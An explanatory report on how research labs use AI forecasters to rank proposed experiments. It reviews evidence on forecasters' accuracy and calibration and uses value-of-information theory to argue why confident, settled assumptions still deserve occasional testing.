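# Using AI forecasters to prioritize experiments without starving tests of settled assumptions

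## What does it mean for an AI forecaster to rank experiments?

An AI forecaster is an AI system that predicts an experiment's result, or the probability of each possible result, before anyone runs it. Research groups have begun to use forecasters to choose which experiments to run, because AI systems now propose far more than any group can afford. Using forecasters this way saves money, but it also tends to give low priority to experiments whose results seem obvious in advance, which include nearly all tests of widely shared beliefs.

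Suppose a lab that trains language models has 100 proposed experiments and enough computing time for ten. Ninety-five test possible improvements, such as a new mixture of training text or a different schedule for the learning rate (how strongly each batch of text changes the model). The other five test things the lab takes for granted. One of these checks whether the lab's standard benchmark, the fixed set of questions on which it scores every model, still tracks how well the models do real work. The lab would give twenty of its past models to engineers for ordinary jobs and see whether the higher-scoring models are also more useful. Everyone expects that they will be, and the forecaster gives that result a 98% probability. The proposal ranks 83rd, so the lab doesn't run it.

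The claim about the benchmark is a settled assumption, which is a claim that researchers rely on but no longer plan to test because they are so confident in it. Its dependants are the projects and conclusions that would have to change if it were false. It has many dependants, because the lab will judge all 95 improvements by their benchmark scores and has kept or dropped years of earlier changes on the same basis. Such measures are sometimes wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, and withheld the official scoring method on four tasks. The AI systems then built their own test sets. The ones Claude Opus 4.5 built, mostly from the data it had for training, often predicted the official scores poorly.

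### Why labs want forecasts

Forecasting an experiment's result costs much less than running the experiment. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent about $6.30 forecasting the results of 16 proposals with Claude Opus 5. A typical experiment in their collection took about 42 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of roughly $127. At those prices, the lab in the example would pay about $40 to score all 100 proposals, $1,270 to run ten of them and $12,700 to run them all. Some experiments cost far more. The runs that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding averaged about 400 chip-hours, or $1,200 each, even though the models were small by the standards of the leading companies.

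Those companies describe the same constraint. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models, says that once Claude can run experiments, the question becomes which ones are worth running, because the work takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It adds that OpenAI's computing capacity also grew over that period, and that computing may limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

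The gap is even wider outside computing, because specimens and telescope time can't be copied. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of growing protein crystals, where the choice of conditions can make the difference between months of productive work and a dead end. A forecast that catches even some of the dead ends saves many times more work than it takes to produce. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) argues more modestly that many promising ideas fail, each failure uses up labour and computing, and a lab gains by first trying the ideas more likely to work.

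Jaffe and Sherburn argue that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can save the computing for experiments whose results are uncertain. This seems right when the prediction is accurate, but the lab can't tell whether it is from the prediction alone, and it no longer tests the assumptions it considers settled.

### Propose, predict, rank, run, record

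The working loop has five steps, and each of them affects what happens to the benchmark test.

A language model usually proposes the experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave models a task, a working solution and its current score, and asked for single, self-contained changes, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. A model prompted this way will hardly ever propose a check on the score itself, so a person may have to add one.

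Next the forecaster reads each proposal, along with a description of the set-up and often the results of earlier experiments, and returns a prediction. Wang and colleagues asked for one number per proposal, the median gain over the lab's current recipe. That is enough to sort the proposals, but it doesn't show how uncertain each forecast is, so a lab that wants to rank by uncertainty also has to ask for the probability of each possible result.

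The ranking step then orders the experiments by their forecasts and sets a cutoff. Wang and colleagues ran three of every 16 proposals. In the workflow that Sehwag and colleagues sketch, researchers review the forecasts for plausibility at this step, take the promising experiments forward and archive the rest. An experiment below the cutoff may still be run later. In Wang and colleagues' multi-round trials, passed-over proposals stayed available, but 16 new ones joined them every round.

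After the run, the lab records what it changed, the conditions, and the result, and the forecaster reads these records in the next round. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probability it gives to a claim before seeing a result, and ends with a posterior, the probability it gives afterward. The posterior from one experiment should serve as the prior for the next. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) documents how a system that skips this update keeps treating findings as new when earlier results already implied them. An experiment that nobody ran adds no result to the records, so the 98% for the benchmark stays the same unless something else changes it.

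### Five ranking rules

"Score best" can mean several things, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

The simplest rule is to run the experiments with the highest predicted gain, meaning those the forecaster expects to improve the model most. Wang and colleagues rank experiments this way. The stated goal of *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a system for managing research ideas under a fixed budget, is to find the single best-scoring idea within that budget. Under this rule, the benchmark test ranks at or near the bottom because it doesn't change the model, so there is no gain to predict.

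A lab could instead rank experiments by uncertainty and run those whose results the forecaster can least predict. For a yes-or-no result, that means a probability near 50%. This is roughly what Jaffe and Sherburn advise, and it ranks the benchmark test low because the forecaster is already 98% sure of the answer. But the rule also gives the highest rank to experiments whose results are noise. For example, whether a model's score will rise or fall when the lab retrains it with a different random seed may be a coin toss, and nobody would learn anything from the answer.

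Expected information gain, which deals with the coin toss, is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment is predicted to bring, whether or not any decision changes. Calculating it requires a prior over the answers to a question and a way to simulate the experiment's possible results. For each simulated result, one computes the posterior and the reduction in uncertainty, then averages the reductions, weighting each by the probability of that result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this method, using one trained model for the beliefs and another to simulate the results. The benchmark test scores poorly on this measure because, at 98%, little uncertainty is left to remove.

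Value of information measures how much better one expects to decide after seeing a result than without it, before subtracting the cost of the test. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, treats expected information gain as a special case of it, in effect the case where all that matters is knowing which hypothesis is true. The benchmark test tends to rank low under this rule too, because the lab would most likely see a yes and carry on as before. The unlikely no is worth little if the lab counts only the choice between two benchmarks, but it could be worth a great deal if the lab also counts the 95 projects that rely on the benchmark.

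The last rule, greatest expected surprise, favours experiments expected to change the forecaster's probabilities most. Bayesian surprise measures how much a result changes the forecaster's prior. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by asking a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, then showing it the result and asking again. A no from the benchmark test would be a very large surprise, but it adds little to the expected surprise because the forecaster gives it only a 2% chance.

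The average of Bayesian surprise over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is expected information gain. Agarwal and colleagues instead count a surprise only when the model's average belief crosses a threshold, normally 50%. This matters for settled assumptions, because a result that lowered the model's average belief in the benchmark claim from 98% to 60% would not count as a surprise, although most labs would find it alarming.

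Many systems add some exploration to their rule, sometimes choosing an option for what it may teach even though another looks better now. Choi and colleagues, for instance, let their system mark each choice as exploiting a highly ranked idea or exploring a neglected or uncertain one. This widens the search but may not test the benchmark itself. Their system scores every idea with the same fixed program, and it cannot choose to test whether that program measures the right thing.

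### Three reasons for neglect

So the test in 83rd place would probably rank low under any of the five rules, at least as labs are likely to apply them. That low ranking may or may not be a mistake.

Ranking the test low may be correct. The benchmark may track real performance well, in which case the test would use a tenth of the round's budget to confirm that. Most settled assumptions presumably deserve most of the trust they get. A lab relies on thousands of them, down to the accuracy of the clocks in its machines, and checking them all would leave no time for other work.

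But the forecaster may also be overconfident. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often claims turn out to be true, so that claims it gives 99% are true 99% of the time. Suppose only 85% of the claims this forecaster gives 98% turn out to be true. Then the chance of a no from the benchmark test is better put at 15% than at 2%, and the ranking should use the higher figure. Sehwag and colleagues found a related gap in the natural sciences. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated results more predictable, while the accuracy of the models tested stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

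A confident error is a false claim to which a forecaster gives a very high probability. Good calibration makes such errors rare, but one in a hundred of the claims at 99% will still be false, and the probability doesn't show which. Settled assumptions may be especially prone to these errors because the forecaster learned from much the same literature as the lab's own researchers. Its agreement with them is therefore weak evidence. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, similarly warns about several AI models that agree with one another after learning from the same data. The choice of data can make this worse. When Wen and colleagues collected papers to train their forecaster, they filtered out non-empirical ones, including papers about "rethinking" and "understanding" a topic. This suited their purpose of predicting which of two methods would win on benchmarks,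 but it probably also removed some of the papers in which researchers question what their field takes for granted.

The remaining possibility is that the forecast is right but the ranking rule leaves out something that matters. Suppose the benchmark really does have a 98% chance of being sound. The 2% chance that the lab has been relying on a bad benchmark may still deserve more attention than a 50% chance that a new learning-rate schedule helps a little, because the schedule affects one project and the benchmark affects all of them. Rules based on highest predicted gain, greatest uncertainty, expected information gain or expected surprise don't account for how many projects depend on a result, and value of information does so only if someone includes those projects in the calculation. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that when a lab ranks candidates one at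 a time, every project can look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. He recommends that research facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. A rule can just as easily leave out knowledge that becomes useful only later. Wang and colleagues use a rule that considers only immediate gain, and they describe how to balance improvement now against knowledge for future decisions as an open question.

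Each of the three reasons for the low rank has a different remedy. If the belief is true, the lab should leave the ranking alone. If the forecaster is overconfident, it needs better probabilities. If the ranking rule omits dependants, the rule needs to change, because better probabilities won't make it include them. A lab can have the last two problems at once. The test ranks 83rd in every case, so the lab cannot tell from the rank which situation it is in. The rest of the text covers when each reason applies.

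## How well do AI systems predict experimental results?

Whether the lab in the example should trust its forecaster's 98% depends on how often such forecasts are right. In tests across machine learning, social science and the natural sciences, language models have usually beaten simple guesses and have often matched or beaten human experts. Researchers have much less evidence about near-certain forecasts, the kind that push tests of settled assumptions down the ranking.

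### Choosing between two research ideas

In BrainBench (2024), an early test, models were better than neuroscientists at telling the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two methods would score better, which is closer to the question a lab faces. Each pair of methods came from a single conference paper, and the winner was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method came out after June 1, 2024, when the training data for the base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

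Even with a tool for finding related papers, GPT-4.1 picked the winner only about 52% of the time. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77%. Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the trained system, though 45 pairs is a small sample. The trained system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had proposed. That figure is probably a better guide than 77% to how it would do on a lab's new proposals.

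Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which list the scores of many methods on one benchmark. A small model (8 billion parameters) trained on these pairs reached 77.1% accuracy, while GPT-5, without that training, reached 61.1%. So a lab with good records of its past experiments can probably train a useful forecaster cheaply.

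Both collections leave out pairs with close results. Wen and colleagues dropped ties, and Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard. Most changes to a mature training recipe probably make little or no difference, so a lab should expect AI forecasters to be less accurate on its own proposals.

### Experiments on people and in the natural sciences

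The best-known results for social science come from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer each version of a survey as a range of Americans would, and used the difference in simulated answers between versions as the predicted effect.

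*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Human forecasters did no better. This means the model put the effects in roughly the right order, but the correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were doubled.

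GPT-4 had not simply memorised the answers. *Nature* published the study in 2026, but the model dates from 2023, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The correlation was low for experiments in real-life settings and for differences between demographic groups. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), however, reports 78% accuracy on 276 real-life economics experiments, with errors especially common in those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

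Models have done much worse in the natural sciences. For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025, and switched off web search so that models couldn't look up the answers. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right. Experts working in their own subfields got about 20%. The scores are low partly because only 40% of the questions were multiple choice. The others asked for an explanation or for a number, which had to fall within an acceptable range, and the numerical questions were the hardest.

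Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. When the models wrote their own, accuracy usually fell, so a forecaster that supplies its own context may do worse than one with none. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, so the 14–26% range is probably out of date.

### Forecasting while research is under way

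Predicting results is only part of choosing experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures the whole skill separately from the ability to write code. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder (always Claude Opus 4.8), writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt was at one of eight tasks, such as choosing training text or aligning a model against hostile prompts, and could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

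Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks with the same Coder, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the amount of computing the baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needs. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because the results differ so much among the eight tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The trend is clearer than any single score, with the multiplier among leading models doubling about every three months since December 2025.

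These tasks have quick, reliable scoring, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but a real drop of that size would mean much of a model's skill at choosing experiments depends on having a reliable score, and the benchmark test checks whether the lab has one.

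Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, on 1,173 experiments that models and people had proposed during these attempts. The forecaster read the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, then predicted the new score. They divided each error by the average change between successive scores in that attempt, so an error of 1 equals that average change. Always predicting the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would be off by at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. They estimated that limit by running 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds.

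The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures, so their error is about 0.41. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

This matters for the argument that nobody needs to run an experiment if a researcher can accurately predict its result. An error of 0.41 is about two-fifths of a typical step. A forecast with that error can rule out an experiment likely to do much worse than the last one, but often can't determine which of two similar changes is better. The forecasts in this test were also single numbers without confidence estimates, so a lab can't tell from them which experiments it could safely skip.

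A ranking that rewards unpredictable results would discourage a lab from repeating experiments, since a repeat is expected to give about the same score. The lab would then keep some improvements that were only luck. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, though this may have been for other reasons.

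AI forecasters can also predict how an experiment will end from its early results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and some of the code. A forecast scored 0 if it was no better than repeating the last value shown, and 1 if it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, which track a model's errors as it trains, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the best curve-fitting program. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program.

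In a separate trial, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each compared 36 pairs of runs that differed only in a change to the code. The change took effect after the part of the run the models could see, and both named the better run every time. But all 36 pairs involved the same change, which froze part of the model being trained early in training. The trial therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 understood this change very reliably, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would understand others.

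The models were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 healthy ones, and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. No method caught half of the failing runs in advance, except a rule based on the same measurement that had defined many of the failures. Failures are also among the outcomes researchers report least often. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while giving models a programming environment and a literature search helped little. If this holds more widely, forecasts will be weakest where nobody has kept records of similar experiments, which is likely to be the case for assumptions that nobody tests.

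Most labs never learn how their low-ranked experiments would have turned out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by attempting every proposed experiment. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. For each, the model set a threshold, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the experiment against four others. A separate model then carried out the experiments.

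Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast that used the average pass rate as the probability for every experiment. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the proposals, predicted results about as well as the one that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

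The models' rankings of experiments were less convincing. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. Top-ranked experiments passed their thresholds 47% of the time and bottom-ranked ones 29%, so the models tended to favour experiments that were likely to succeed. The auditors were also AI models, and there was no human comparison.

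### How often are near-certain forecasts wrong?

A lab deciding whether to skip a benchmark test needs to know how often a forecaster's near-certain predictions fail, and average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose two forecasters each predict 1,000 results, giving a probability of 98% to 200 of their predictions and lower probabilities to the rest. The first is wrong on four of those 200, or one in 50, and the second on 40, or one in five, though both are 80% accurate overall.

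Sehwag and colleagues found that experts, unlike the models, could tell which results they were able to predict. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% even when they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The experts' ratings of how predictable each result was also separated the questions the models got right from those they got wrong. So a lab using models of that generation would have done better to ask experts which forecasts to trust. Even so, the experts were wrong on about one in five of the questions they considered most predictable.

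Newer models don't all err in the same direction. In Kanke's October 2026 trials, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave higher probabilities than the rates at which their experiments passed, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave lower ones. A lab would need to check whether the model it uses is overconfident or underconfident before correcting its forecasts.

None of these studies reports how often forecasters are wrong when they give an experimental result a probability above 95%. Several couldn't have measured this, because their forecasters gave a winner, a score or a rating on a five-point scale instead of a probability. Kanke collected probabilities but reports only averages across all of them.

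The closest 2026 figures come from tasks other than predicting experimental results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined how models from six companies answered questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence in its answers at about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was hard to find.

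These figures depend on how the answers were marked. Under the original marking, the six companies' models gave a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional re-marking cut that share to about 50% and also reduced the number of wrong answers, so the 82% accuracy figure may be too low. But many confident errors remained under every marking scheme. Nobody has shown that an 18% error rate would carry over to experiments, but if it did, the chance of a no from the benchmark test would be nine times what the forecaster says.

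Mathematics provides a more extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model picked 87 open conjectures and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). It was overconfident at every level of probability, yet its estimates still helped rank the conjectures by how likely it was to succeed.

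This combination could easily mislead a lab. To choose the ten most promising improvements from a list, the lab only needs the forecaster to rank them correctly, and if those choices succeed, it may conclude that the forecaster is reliable. But to decide whether to check a settled assumption, the lab needs accurate probabilities, because a test is worth much more if the chance of a surprise is 18% than if it is 2%.

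Football forecasts are more encouraging. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave to a win, draw or loss roughly matched how often each occurred. The models predicted the correct result in 49.8% of the matches where they were least confident and 73.1% of those where they were most confident. However, football has many past results to learn from, and few matches justify a probability near 98%.

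A lab could check its own forecaster, and gross overconfidence would show up quickly. Of 100 claims given a 98% chance of being true, a well-calibrated forecaster should get about two wrong, while one that is right 82% of the time would get about 18 wrong. Smaller gaps are harder to detect. A forecaster that is right 95% of the time would average five errors per 100 claims, but it would make four or fewer in over 40% of such samples, and a well-calibrated forecaster could easily make that many too. Telling those two apart takes several hundred near-certain forecasts with known results.

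### Few of the questions concern settled assumptions

Even several hundred results wouldn't help much if they came from the wrong kind of experiment. Most of these forecasting benchmarks draw on published papers, which usually report a new method or effect. A lab that tested its own standard benchmark and found that it worked would struggle to publish the result, and it might never run the test in the first place.

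Kanke's experiments were new, but a model proposed each one just after reading a paper, and 66% of the experiments built on that paper. Another 24% checked one of its claims, but the papers were only a few weeks old, so few people could have come to rely on those claims yet. The models were also told that an experiment "is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance", which would discourage most tests of settled assumptions.

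Published results are also skewed towards success. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a finding that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee argues that models trained on such papers will expect too many experiments to succeed. He proposes checking this against completed clinical trials, but reports no results from such a check. The low probabilities from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the effect, if it exists, doesn't dominate in every model.

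A forecaster may have read hundreds of papers that rely on a settled assumption and none that tested it, so its 98% confidence in the assumption may reflect how often people repeat it. A benchmark built only from published tests wouldn't fix this, because tests that overturn a belief are more likely to be published than tests that confirm it, and the benchmark would probably contain too many overturned beliefs.

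*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 well-known findings about the effects of policies. Some were obvious, and others were counter-intuitive, such as the finding that fining parents for collecting children late from day care made lateness more common. For 26 of the cases, the models had to classify the policy's effect as an increase, a decrease or no significant difference.

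On those 26 cases, accuracy was about the same whether the finding was obvious (68.2%), ambiguous (72.9%) or counter-intuitive (69%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. Only eight of the 26 cases were counter-intuitive, and GPT-5.2, the best of the four models, got 94.5% on those. The findings were probably also in the models' training data. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasters fail to predict surprising results, and newer models may do better still.

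In the same study, asking the same question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to make the same mistake each time. So a forecaster that gives 98% ten times in a row may be no more reliable than one that gives it once.

He also tried adding a false claim to the question, that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect. Accuracy across the 26 cases was 72% without the claim and 34.2% with it. A proposal to test a settled assumption will often mention that nearly everyone accepts it. The lab could ask for the forecast again without that sentence and see whether the answer is still 98%.

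## What is a test of a confident belief worth?

Even if a lab could trust its forecaster's probabilities, it would still have to decide whether to pay for a test that will probably confirm what it already believes. Using value of information theory, a branch of decision theory, the lab can express the test's expected benefit in the same units as its cost. By this measure, testing a confident belief often costs more than it is worth. But a small error in the probability can reverse that conclusion, and so can valuing each run of the test separately.

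### The best choice before and after a test

The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing a result, minus the expected payoff of the best choice now. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the payoff after the test is an average over all the results it could give:

value of information = Σ P(r) × max E[payoff | r] − max E[payoff]

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, and "max" means taking the choice with the highest expected payoff. A lab should run the test if its value exceeds its cost.

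Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer put this in general form in their 1961 book on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard extended it later that decade. Their definitions differ slightly. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the gain in expected utility, while Howard used the most one should pay to learn the answer. The two agree if each extra unit of payoff matters as much as the last, a fair assumption for a lab counting hours of computing.

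Suppose a lab is about to train a model using a compact number format that makes its chips run faster. Everyone there assumes that the format does no harm. If the lab uses it and the assumption is false, the lab will have to discard the run and lose 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Switching to the older, slower format would take an extra 200 GPU-hours whether or not the assumption is true. The expected loss from using the compact format is 2,000 GPU-hours times the chance that the assumption is false, so the lab should switch only if that chance is above 10%.

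A perfect test of the assumption would take 50 GPU-hours. If the forecaster gives a 1% chance that the assumption is false, the lab expects to lose 20 GPU-hours by carrying on untested. With the test, it would switch only in the 1% of cases where the format does harm, for an expected loss of 2 GPU-hours. The test would therefore save an expected 18 GPU-hours, which is 1% of the 1,800 that a timely switch would save. That is well below the 50 it would take, so the lab should carry on without it.

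At a 5% chance, the same test is worth 90 GPU-hours and the lab should run it. The break-even point is about 2.8%.

Testing 100 assumptions like this one would take a lab 5,000 GPU-hours. If each had a 1% chance of being false, the lab would expect to find one false assumption and save 1,800 GPU-hours. If each had a 5% chance, it would expect to find five and save 9,000. A forecaster that gave 99% confidence where 95% was right would still look very accurate, but if the lab skipped the tests as a result, it would miss an expected net saving of 4,000 GPU-hours.

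### Why free information never hurts in expectation

Cost is the only reason not to run the test at 1%. If it were free, the lab should run it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the same holds for any free observation. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the proof and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931.

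The proof starts from the fact that the lab can ignore the result of a free test and do what it would have done anyway, which leaves its expected payoff unchanged. Choosing the best action after each result can't do worse than that. It does better unless one action is best whatever the result, in which case the test is worth nothing.

Good's theorem assumes that the lab starts with a definite probability, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximizes expected payoff. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can fail when probabilities are imprecise, such as when a lab will say only that the chance is "between 1% and 5%". The lab can avoid this problem by settling on a single number, such as 3%.

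The guarantee also holds only on average. Free information can still lead a lab to a worse choice in a particular case, because most real tests sometimes give wrong results.

### When one run is worth nothing

Suppose the perfect test isn't available, but the lab can train two small models, one in each format, and compare them. This noisy test indicates harm in 80% of cases where the format does harm, but also in 10% of cases where it doesn't.

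If the belief has a 5% chance of being false, an alarm raises that chance to about 30%, so the lab would switch. A run has a 4% chance of giving a correct alarm, which saves 1,800 GPU-hours, and a 9.5% chance of giving a false one, which wastes 200. The average gain is 72 GPU-hours and the average loss is 19, so one run is worth 53. False alarms are more than twice as likely as correct ones, but each wastes much less compute than a correct one saves.

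If the initial chance of a fault is 1%, an alarm raises it only to 7.5%. False alarms are so much more common than real faults that the lab should still carry on. It should also carry on if there is no alarm, so neither result would change its decision. By Good's theorem, the test is worth exactly zero, even though it would change the lab's beliefs.

A better detection rate wouldn't help. If the test caught every harmful case but still raised false alarms 10% of the time, an alarm would raise the chance of harm from 1% to only 9.2%. The lab needs a test with fewer false alarms. When the initial chance of harm is 1%, a single run with 80% detection has value only if its false-alarm rate is below about 7.3%.

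Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give a similar case from food safety. A regulator must decide whether to allow a solvent for decaffeinating coffee, and is unsure how much coffee people drink, how much solvent stays in it and how strongly the solvent causes cancer (its potency). Perfect information would be most valuable for potency, which is by far the most uncertain of the three. But potency is hard to measure, and with illustrative figures for each study's accuracy, research on the solvent left in coffee was worth about 100 times as much as research on potency.

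### Why a second run can be worth more than the first

Running the noisy test twice is worth about 9.5 GPU-hours even when the belief has only a 1% chance of being false, although a single run looks useless. Two alarms would raise that chance to 39%, and the lab would switch. This assumes that errors in the two runs are independent. If a bug in the comparison caused the first false alarm, it would probably cause another.

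The first run gives the second its value. After one alarm, the chance that the belief is false is 7.5%, close enough to 10% for another alarm to matter, so a further run is worth 89 GPU-hours. The probability of one alarm is 10.7%, so the option of a further run has an expected value of about 9.5 GPU-hours (10.7% of 89).

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that this holds generally. If no result from one source of information could change the decision by itself, consulting that source never lowers the expected value of another and may raise it. In one of their examples, a source worth nothing alone makes another 25% more valuable. A source can lower another's value only if one of its results could change the decision by itself, as with the noisy test at 5%, where one run is worth 53 GPU-hours and a second adds less than three.

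The table shows what happens at 1% if the lab commits to a fixed number of runs and switches only when the combined results justify it.

| Number of runs | Total value (GPU-hours) | Added by the last run | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The added value generally rises and then declines, but unevenly, because the number of alarms needed to justify a switch goes up in whole steps. The total cannot exceed 18, the value of a perfect test.

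In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) studied how to divide a budget of measurements among several alternatives to find the best one. They found that the value added by each new measurement of an alternative can rise at first but eventually falls. As a result, ignoring some alternatives completely can be better than measuring all of them a little.

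The same applies to settled assumptions. Suppose the lab has ten assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false and the same stakes as the number format, and it can do only ten noisy runs. One run on each assumption is worth nothing. Two runs on each of five assumptions are worth about 48 GPU-hours in total, even if the lab picks the five at random.

The knowledge gradient, a common ranking rule described in Powell and Ryzhov's *Optimal Learning* (2018), scores each experiment by the value of running it once. This is the best rule if the lab can run only one more experiment. However, when results are noisy, the value of a single run can be as small as one ten-billionth, and the rule then gives almost no guidance. Powell and Ryzhov compare relying on a single noisy run to judging a new player by whether the team wins one match.

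Their remedy is to find the number of runs with the highest average value per run, and rank the experiment by that average. In the table, that number is two, with an average value of 4.8 GPU-hours per run. Powell and Ryzhov note that this only makes sense if the lab can do that many runs.

The lab can do better still by starting the second run only after the first raises an alarm. This plan has the same value as always running twice, 9.5 GPU-hours, but needs only 1.1 runs on average. If each run took 5 GPU-hours, the plan would use about 5.5, which is less than the test is worth, while always running twice would use 10, which is more than it is worth. A forecaster that scored one run at a time would reject the test even if it needed almost no compute.

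A promised follow-up can make an otherwise worthless first step worthwhile in other settings too. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) shows that the prospect of free information later can lead people to gather more now.

### Is a little information always worthless?

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the expected payoff. Any information that is worth something must therefore become more valuable per unit over some range before its value levels off.

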